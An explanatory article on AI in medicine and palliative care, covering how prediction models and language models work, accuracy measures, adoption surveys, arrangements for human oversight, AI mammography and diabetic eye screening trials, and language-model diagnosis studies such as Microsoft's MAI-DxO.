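# AI in medical and palliative care, and human oversight of it

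## How medical AI works and what human oversight means

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does work that used to need a clinician's trained judgement, such as finding a tumour on a scan, estimating the chance that a patient will die within a year, suggesting a diagnosis or writing up a consultation. Hospitals, clinics and hospices use it at nearly every stage of care, from screening healthy people to looking after the dying. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, overrule and stop such a system. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. Yet Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people often propose oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve.

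### Prediction models and large language models

Most medical AI is either a prediction model or a large language model. A prediction model is trained on past cases and turns a patient's data into a score or a category. A large language model is trained on text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language.

To build a prediction model that looks for breast cancer, developers collect many thousands of old mammograms and label each one with whether the woman turned out to have cancer. The model begins with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, and uses them to compute a score for each image. The training procedure compares the score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds, the developers test the model on mammograms they kept out of training.

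Some medical AI programs use facts about the patient, such as age, a blood value or the number of recent admissions, instead of images. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A doctor can read the weights and see how each fact affects the result. Most programs that read scans use neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of such sums. These networks may have millions of weights, and nobody can interpret them in the same way.

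The model's output is usually a number between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the software raises a flag, and that choice is a medical judgement about which mistakes are worse. If the labels in the training data record doctors' diagnoses, the model will tend to miss what those doctors missed. The model also learns from past data, so its accuracy can decline if a hospital buys new scanners or its patients change, a problem known as drift.

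Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. A clinician types in a question, perhaps with a patient's notes and test results (many models also accept images), and the model produces a reply one piece at a time. Nothing in that basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a reply can be fluent and wrong, or cite a study that does not exist.

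Clinical products use retrieval to try to limit this. The software searches a library of medical sources, gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, and has it write an answer with references. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for US clinicians, works this way, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. A doctor can check the references, but they do not guarantee that the answer reflects the source accurately or that the source applies to the patient. A JAMA editorial raised this caution in October 2026, and the French-language blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises it.

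### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A flagged patient most wants to know how likely she is to be ill. That requires a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, with software that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

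| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Among 10,000 people, the software finds 54 of the 60 cancers. It also flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, which makes 497 false alarms. Only 54 of the 551 flagged people have cancer, a positive predictive value of about 10%. The test is good by most standards, but this value is low because healthy people so heavily outnumber sick ones. In a specialist clinic where 600 of every 10,000 patients have cancer, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 53%. A value measured at one hospital may therefore be misleading at another.

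Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but find only 45 cancers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The software in the example would normally have an area of at least 0.92, which would look excellent in a journal even though nine in ten of its alarms at the original threshold would be false.

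The area under the curve depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. If a model gave every patient exactly half of their true risk of dying this year, its ranking and area under the curve would be the same as if the risks were correct, but a patient with a score of 20% would face a risk of 40%. A hospital could still use the model to find its 50 sickest patients, but a doctor could not rely on its scores to tell a family what to expect.

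These measures are harder to apply to language models because a free-text answer has no score or threshold. Evaluators must first decide what counts as a right answer and then grade each reply, and much of the result depends on how they do this.

### How widely clinicians use AI

Prediction models often reach hospitals as medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises for sale. The agency keeps a public list of devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries after the 4 September 2026 update. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,230 of them in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. Mesko also reports that, as of that month, none used a large language model or other generative AI.

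The FDA's list counts products authorized for sale and does not show how many hospitals use them. It also omits much software that the FDA does not regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded from regulation administrative programs, electronic records and some software that advises clinicians. Advisory software is excluded only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The list also leaves out the language models that doctors consult every day.

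Surveys are a better guide to those. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% reported using at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81%, but 72% is the safer figure because the 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

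Most of this use is for research and paperwork rather than bedside decisions. Among the AMA's respondents, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document visits and billing. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Daily use has also become common. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians told Doximity, an online network for doctors, that they use AI every day. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* puts daily use of generative AI alone at 52% for doctors and 44% for nurses. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, though their figures for doctors are similar.

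Usage records avoid the weaknesses of self-report. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in JAMA of about 950,000 US clinicians who had used OpenEvidence. The number active each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians asked about treatment and management in roughly a third of their queries, and about diagnosis in only 14%. The share of queries outside a physician's own specialty ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Doctors are least equipped to notice wrong answers to such queries. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that three of the researchers came from OpenEvidence and that the study could not show whether the answers were right or whether care improved.

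### Palliative care and hospice

Palliative care relieves suffering in serious illness, at any stage and alongside treatment. A man having chemotherapy for lung cancer may see a palliative team for years about pain, breathlessness or fear. Hospice care focuses on comfort for people expected to die soon. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice when doctors certify that the patient probably has six months or less to live. Patients who enrol generally give up treatment aimed at curing the illness.

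People often confuse palliative care with hospice, and the confusion matters when a hospital adopts software that predicts death. A prediction bears directly on who qualifies for hospice. It is at best a proxy for who needs palliative care, because that need arises from symptoms and distress, and someone with ten years to live may have plenty of both. Patients who think palliative care means they are dying may also refuse help that would have made treatment easier to bear.

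### Three arrangements for oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to assign it to particular people, train them and give them time to do it. Those people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk. They need enough understanding to recognise problems and the power to act on them. Giving overseers responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control.

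Medical AI systems differ in how much of each case a person sees. In case-by-case review, a clinician approves each AI output before it takes effect. For example, software drafts a note from a recording of the visit, and the doctor reads, corrects and signs it. In supervision by exception, the AI acts and people handle escalated cases or audit a sample of cases. A hospital laboratory might let software release normal blood counts into the record and hold abnormal ones for a technologist. An AI system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician approving that case. At a diabetes check-up, for example, a camera photographs the patient's retina and software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor reading the photograph first.

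Strictly speaking, the software that releases normal blood counts is also autonomous. "Supervision by exception" describes what people do around such a system, and some autonomous systems have very little supervision of this kind.

In the screening example, if clinicians review only the 551 people whom the software flagged, they can dismiss most of the false alarms but cannot catch the six missed cancers, which are among the other 9,449 people. A random audit of 500 of those people would include none of the six about seven times in ten. Clinicians would see the scans of all six patients if they read all 10,000, but that would restore the workload that the clinic bought the software to reduce.

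Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which someone tracks results across many patients and has the model retrained if it drifts. In their example, software looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews its flags, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift. With six months of data, the officer may notice a slow decline in accuracy that the doctor on shift could miss.

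### What oversight is for

People want oversight for different reasons, and an arrangement that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Catching errors is the most familiar aim of human oversight. To do this, a person must be able to detect mistakes, have time to look for them, and resist automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine. Doctors must also avoid overruling correct advice, which adds errors of their own. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for the demanding case in which people overrule the bad outputs and trust the good ones, so that people and AI together do better than either would alone.

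A second aim of human oversight is to keep someone accountable. When a doctor signs a report, the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation and hold responsible. But a doctor who signs 80 reports in an hour is just as accountable as one who reads each one carefully, and will catch far fewer mistakes.

Respecting the patient's values is another separate matter, because it would still be necessary if the software never made mistakes. A model might correctly estimate that another round of chemotherapy will add two months to a patient's life. One patient might want those months to reach a daughter's wedding, while another would rather be at home without the nausea. A more accurate model wouldn't settle which of them should have the treatment, so someone has to ask what each patient wants. Such questions arise throughout medicine, and constantly in palliative care.

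The last aim is to be able to stop a system. A hospital might be able to do this without checking individual outputs, if it has a named person in charge, a limit on errors that triggers a shutdown, and a manual procedure that the staff still practise. Even a hospital that checks every output might be unable to stop the system if nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch it off, or if the staff no longer remember how to work without it.

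## Reading scans and images

Most of the AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. Breast screening has become the main place to test such software, because it covers very large numbers of apparently healthy women and it later becomes clear which of them had cancer. In 2018, the FDA allowed software to screen for diabetic eye disease and give a result without a doctor looking at the image.

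### From image to score

A digital mammogram is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Most image models are convolutional neural networks, whose first layers slide small filters across this grid. One filter might produce high values at edges, and another at bright specks. Later layers combine these values into larger patterns, such as a cluster of specks or a lump with spiky edges, and the last layer turns the result into a score. The filters are among the weights that training adjusts, so nobody designs them by hand.

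Vara MG, a commercial program used in German breast screening, is a typical example. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that its developers used more than two million images. The labels came from radiologists' reports, biopsies and outlines radiologists had drawn around findings on more than 200,000 of the images. The developers checked each "normal" label against the woman's next screening. The program scores each image, takes account of any earlier mammograms, and produces one number between 0 and 1 for the whole examination.

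The developers then chose two thresholds, using separate sets of old mammograms. About 60% of examinations fall below the lower threshold, and the program tags these as normal. About 1.5% fall above the upper one and can trigger an alert. The program leaves the rest unlabelled.

A threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 old mammograms, the software found 54% of the cancers detected over 39 months, while the first human reader found 44%. When the researchers ran it on live images at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold because these images differed from the old ones.

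### Ways of dividing the work

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, but the radiologists still miss cancers. German screening found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiologists are also scarce, so a programme might buy software to find more cancers, save reading time, or both. The main ways of using the software differ in which scans a person still reads.

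| Arrangement | What the software does | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Highlights suspicious areas | Every scan |
| Sorting | Moves urgent scans up the queue, or sets how many people read each scan | Every scan |
| Extra reader | Sends some scans that the radiologists passed to a further review | Every scan |
| Replacing a reader | Takes the place of one of two radiologists | Every scan, once instead of twice |
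| Clearing normal scans | Signs off the scans with the lowest scores | Only the remaining scans |
| Deciding alone | Gives the result for every scan | No scan before the result takes effect |

Using AI as an extra reader is the most cautious choice because it leaves the existing system in place, but it saves no reading time. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that this approach found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women in Hungary. Replacing a reader with AI saves time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, gives the results of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which compared ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the margin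 the researchers had set for calling it no worse.

In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found that marks from AI raised detection from 5.0 to 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. The reviewers calculated an average effect across three such studies but advised against using it, because each study had tested a different way of using AI. For the same reason, there is no single answer to whether AI improves breast screening.

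### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The AI both sorted and marked the images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in south-west Sweden. A computer assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard reading after a radiographer had taken the images. The women and radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

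In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. When the software failed to produce a score, in 0.7% of cases, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also circle suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images first and turn the circles on at the end. They then cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or took the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the top 1% of scores, they were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of this group, so they were not just following the software.

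The researchers showed radiologists the scores because they hoped a low score would make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high score would make them look more closely. This influence can do harm when the score is wrong.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
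| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% is a reduction in readings, not hours, though the number of joint meetings hardly changed.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has surgery for one is worse off for having been screened. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding breast tissue, and most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI did not increase detection of the mildest non-invasive kind. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I tumours, which look the least aggressive under a microscope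 (100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group).

The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The researchers set a limit in advance: the AI group's rate could be no more than 20% higher than the control group's. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that it was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its target, but chance could easily explain the 12% difference. The press release carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless attributed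 the difference to AI.

The interval rates work out at about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported reading therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even allowing for chance, this suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Nobody yet knows how many there are of each kind. This uncertainty also affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, because the calculation counts finding a harmless cancer as a success. Results from later screening rounds should reduce the uncertainty, but the trial did not measure deaths.

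The MASAI trial is still the best available evidence on AI in breast screening, but it covered one region of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine, one AI program and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. Swedish radiologists recall unusually few women for further tests. Results might differ in a programme that recalls more women or has less experienced radiologists.

### The PRAIM study

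Germany's PRAIM study was much larger and closer to ordinary practice. It included 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use Vara's AI software. If at least one did, the examination counted towards the AI group. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The software tagged low-scoring examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for high-scoring ones. The radiologist first read these without help, and if she judged one to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked and a prompt to reconsider. This order keeps the software from influencing her first impression. In the AI group the alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases. Doctors eventually diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women, although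 the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a great deal.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched for practical reasons. For instance, the older program had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. But this habit added easy cases to the AI group and left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally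 likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal.

Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000) than in the control group (38.4). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model, which can correct only for recorded differences. If a radiologist chose the program after noticing something in the image, the model would not account for that. The researchers' checks found no sign of remaining bias, but only random assignment, as in MASAI, could rule it out. PRAIM is more useful as evidence that the approach works across many sites and five makes of machine.

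The extra cancers detected in PRAIM also raise a stronger concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of non-invasive cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The 2025 paper had no interval-cancer results, so it could not resolve this concern.

The researchers also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 "normal" examinations would have been missed. The true number may be higher, because radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, about half as long as on unlabelled ones, and may have overlooked other cancers. Radiologists in the control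 group found cancers at a higher rate among examinations that the software rated as normal (25 in 107,164). The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group look less carefully, though the numbers are small and the two groups already differed at the start.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many do not get them.

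In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. A staff member with a few hours' training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One part of the software checks within seconds whether the images are usable and, if not, prompts the operator to try again or use drops to widen the pupils. Another part detects particular kinds of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into a result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result is either that the patient needs to see an eye specialist or that they should come back for screening in 12 months.

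The FDA based its decision partly on a trial at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Some of the researchers had ties to the company that made the software. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and could fully analyse the results of 819. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged who had more than mild retinopathy, using better photographs and a second kind of scan. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Adjusted for how the trial recruited people, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

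About 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease. The others would have had an eye examination they did not strictly need, but no treatment, because a specialist sees every patient before any treatment. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 had the disease and would have waited a year for their next check. The software did flag all 16 people with the most advanced form.

The software could not get usable photographs for 33 of the 852 people the reading centre had graded, even after repeated attempts. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so treating an unreadable image as a negative result would be dangerous. Clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine in the United States refer patients with unreadable images to a specialist, along with the positive cases. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 people referred there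 by either software or a primary care clinician, and linked AI screening to more visits to eye specialists by patients at risk.

Despite its early start, autonomous AI screening for diabetic retinopathy reached few Americans in the years for which national data exist. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* covers the records of nearly five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Clinics used autonomous screening for 58 of every 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. The researchers named cost, low awareness and difficulty fitting the test into a clinic's routine among the obstacles. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but some may seldom use it.

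The number of available products has grown faster. Three systems now have FDA clearance. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) reports 13 certified systems that work with little or no human reading.

National programmes tend to keep people involved. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that Scotland has used software to sort images since 2011 and that Singapore uses it nationwide, with human graders still part of the process. In the model that researchers evaluated for England, software reviews the images first, then people grade every image it flags and audit a random 10% of those it clears.

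Products differ so much that a good result for one is little guide to how another will perform. When researchers ran eight certified systems on the same 201,438 screening visits in London, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without retinopathy. They would have reduced human graders' work by between 26% and 77%. Local conditions also matter. In a study in Thailand, where some sites had poor lighting and weak internet connections, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images.

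### Why autonomy came first in eye screening

IDx-DR determines only whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. This narrow scope made the software much easier to test, but it also means that nobody is looking for other problems. In the trial, the software cleared 13 people with signs that can point to age-related damage of the retina and six with a sign of possible glaucoma. About two of those six probably had glaucoma. A doctor told Harvard Public Health that the software could also miss a cancer inside the eye. An eye specialist examining the same patient might notice any of these.

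Researchers can also check the software's answers against specialists' grades, which follow an established scale for retinopathy. The result depends on how good that check is. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analyzed. Sensitivity fell to 87% in the clinic trial, partly because the experts there had better images and could see disease that the software's photographs did not show.

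Most of the software's errors are tolerable because it refers the patients it flags to a specialist. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes are supposed to have anyway, and retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for the next annual screening to catch a case the last one missed. These safeguards fail if patients do not return for screening or if no specialist is available to see the ones the software flags.

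The quality of the alternative to AI may matter most. Abràmoff and colleagues noted that fewer than half of people with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative to the software was no examination. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, described in Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

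Breast screening meets the same conditions fairly well. The question is narrow, a biopsy can settle it, and a woman with a suspicious scan has further tests before any treatment. But in Europe the software would be compared with two radiologists, and a woman it wrongly cleared might wait two years for another scan. A programme can also cut its readings by nearly half, as MASAI did, and still have a radiologist look at every woman's images. Removing that last radiologist would have to save enough extra work to justify missing the cancers that only a person would have found.

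### Chest X-rays and pathology

Chest X-rays fit the conditions less well. The doctor who orders one often wants to know why a patient is short of breath, and the image can show pneumonia, a collapsed lung, fluid, an enlarged heart, a broken rib or a tumour. Software that clears a chest X-ray as normal must correctly rule out all of these. The patient is usually already ill, so a missed finding can do harm within hours, and there is no routine screening the next year to catch it. A narrower task, such as picking out people who need a laboratory test for tuberculosis, is much more like eye screening.

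The right answer can also be hard to establish, even for a simple question. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used 50 knee X-rays from a public collection that labelled each as showing arthritis or not. A radiologist and two trainees regraded them and judged 23 to be indeterminate. The researchers had asked 51 high-school students to classify the images with and without an AI program. AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were checked against the collection's labels. On the 27 clear images, checked against the new grades, the gain was smaller (78.4% to 80.8%) and could have been due to chance.

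The panel was small and its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so the new grades are not definitive either. Findings about knees may not apply to chests. But early pneumonia and slight enlargement of the heart also have no sharp boundary with normal, and a study that forces such cases into "yes" or "no" could misjudge an AI system in the same way.

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from cells and tissue, can disagree about what a sample shows. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses this problem in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One requirement for the diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow, and experts sometimes disagree about which cells are plasma cells by enough to change the diagnosis. A model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's habits, while labels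 decided by majority vote do not record which cells were borderline. Gitau's argument is conceptual and does not measure any product's performance, but it shows why a reported accuracy of 94% may mean only that the software usually agrees with one group of experts.

Pathology also lacks the safeguard of referral that eye screening has. A patient with a suspicious retinal photograph sees a specialist, who can correct a false positive. A pathologist's report is often the final check before treatment, and a false positive for myeloma could lead to chemotherapy. Gitau suggests building software that declines to classify uncertain cells and passes them to a pathologist. This would provide some of the protection of a referral, as long as the software's confidence is a good predictor of its errors. Neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident, so a hospital would need to test whether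 it is before relying on the software.

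## Language models in diagnosis

Diagnosis usually starts with a symptom such as pain or tiredness, before anyone knows which disease to test for. Language models can help at this stage because they work in ordinary language and, unlike software built to screen for a single condition such as diabetic eye disease, are not tied to a fixed list of diseases. They now outscore general doctors by a wide margin on difficult simulated cases. There is much less evidence on whether using them makes patients healthier.

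### Working through a case

A doctor begins with the patient's main complaint and lists the diseases that could explain it, which is called a differential diagnosis. She then looks for the question or test that would change the list most, revises the list based on the result, and repeats this until she is confident enough to act.

Suppose 1,000 men have the same chest pain and breathlessness, and 200 of them have a blood clot in the lungs. A blood test for clots has 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity. It is negative for 10 of the men with a clot and 320 of those without one, so a man with a negative result has about a 3% chance of a clot. It is positive for 190 men with a clot and 480 without, so a positive result raises the chance only from 20% to 28%. The test can therefore help rule out a clot, but it is nearly useless for confirming one.

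A language model does not normally do this arithmetic. Developers try to make its answers more reliable by having it write out its working at every turn of the conversation. Google's diagnostic chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), is an example. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, explain that AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing facts and a draft plan, and uses these to generate its next question. Before giving any assessment, it summarises the patient's story and asks for corrections.

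In most early evaluations of language models, researchers supplied the history, examination and test results in one document and asked for the diagnosis. Someone had already decided which facts mattered and which tests to order, which is often the hardest part. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that such evaluations can hide serious weaknesses, such as settling on an answer too early or ordering every test available. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study of 2,400 real hospital cases in which models that diagnosed accurately did not necessarily gather information, interpret laboratory results or follow guidelines well.

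Real records are a harder test than polished case reports, even when staff have already collected the facts. Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* quotes a news report in Science about a model that assessed emergency patients early in their visits, when little information was available. It gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians. With only 76 cases, that lead amounts to roughly ten patients.

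### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, Science published a Microsoft study that required doctors and AI systems to gather the facts themselves. The researchers took 304 difficult hospital cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching and turned each into a simulation. Each simulation opens with a short summary of the patient, and the doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

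A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the whole case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It rejects vague requests for "blood work", so anyone who wants a blood count must order it by name. It also does not interpret results or give hints.

The published cases could not include every test someone might order. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available" when a result was missing, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. When physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for the 2025 version of the study, they flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

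Another model, the "judge", scores the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues count a score of 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 means the answer misses a detail but would lead to much the same care. In the 2025 version, doctors agreed with the judge's verdict on 107 of 112 diagnoses, and in four of the other five they thought the verdict was too strict.

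The AI system in the study, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions and procedures that developers can run with different companies' language models. One model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors and inconsistencies. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

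The Chinese-language article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026) recounts one of the study's examples. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach bypass and lack of fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

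MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 36% is a fairer comparison than Microsoft's earlier figures. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced the first version, reported that it was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. But the researchers barred those physicians from using search engines or other outside sources, partly because the physicians could have found the published cases online. With references allowed, the ratio falls to about 2.3 on the hard cases and is 1.7 on the emergency cases.

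Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying language model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it. The panel made a bigger difference to the estimated cost of tests, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. The Ukrainian-language report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) notes that stronger base models also account for much of the improvement in the Science study, whose best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

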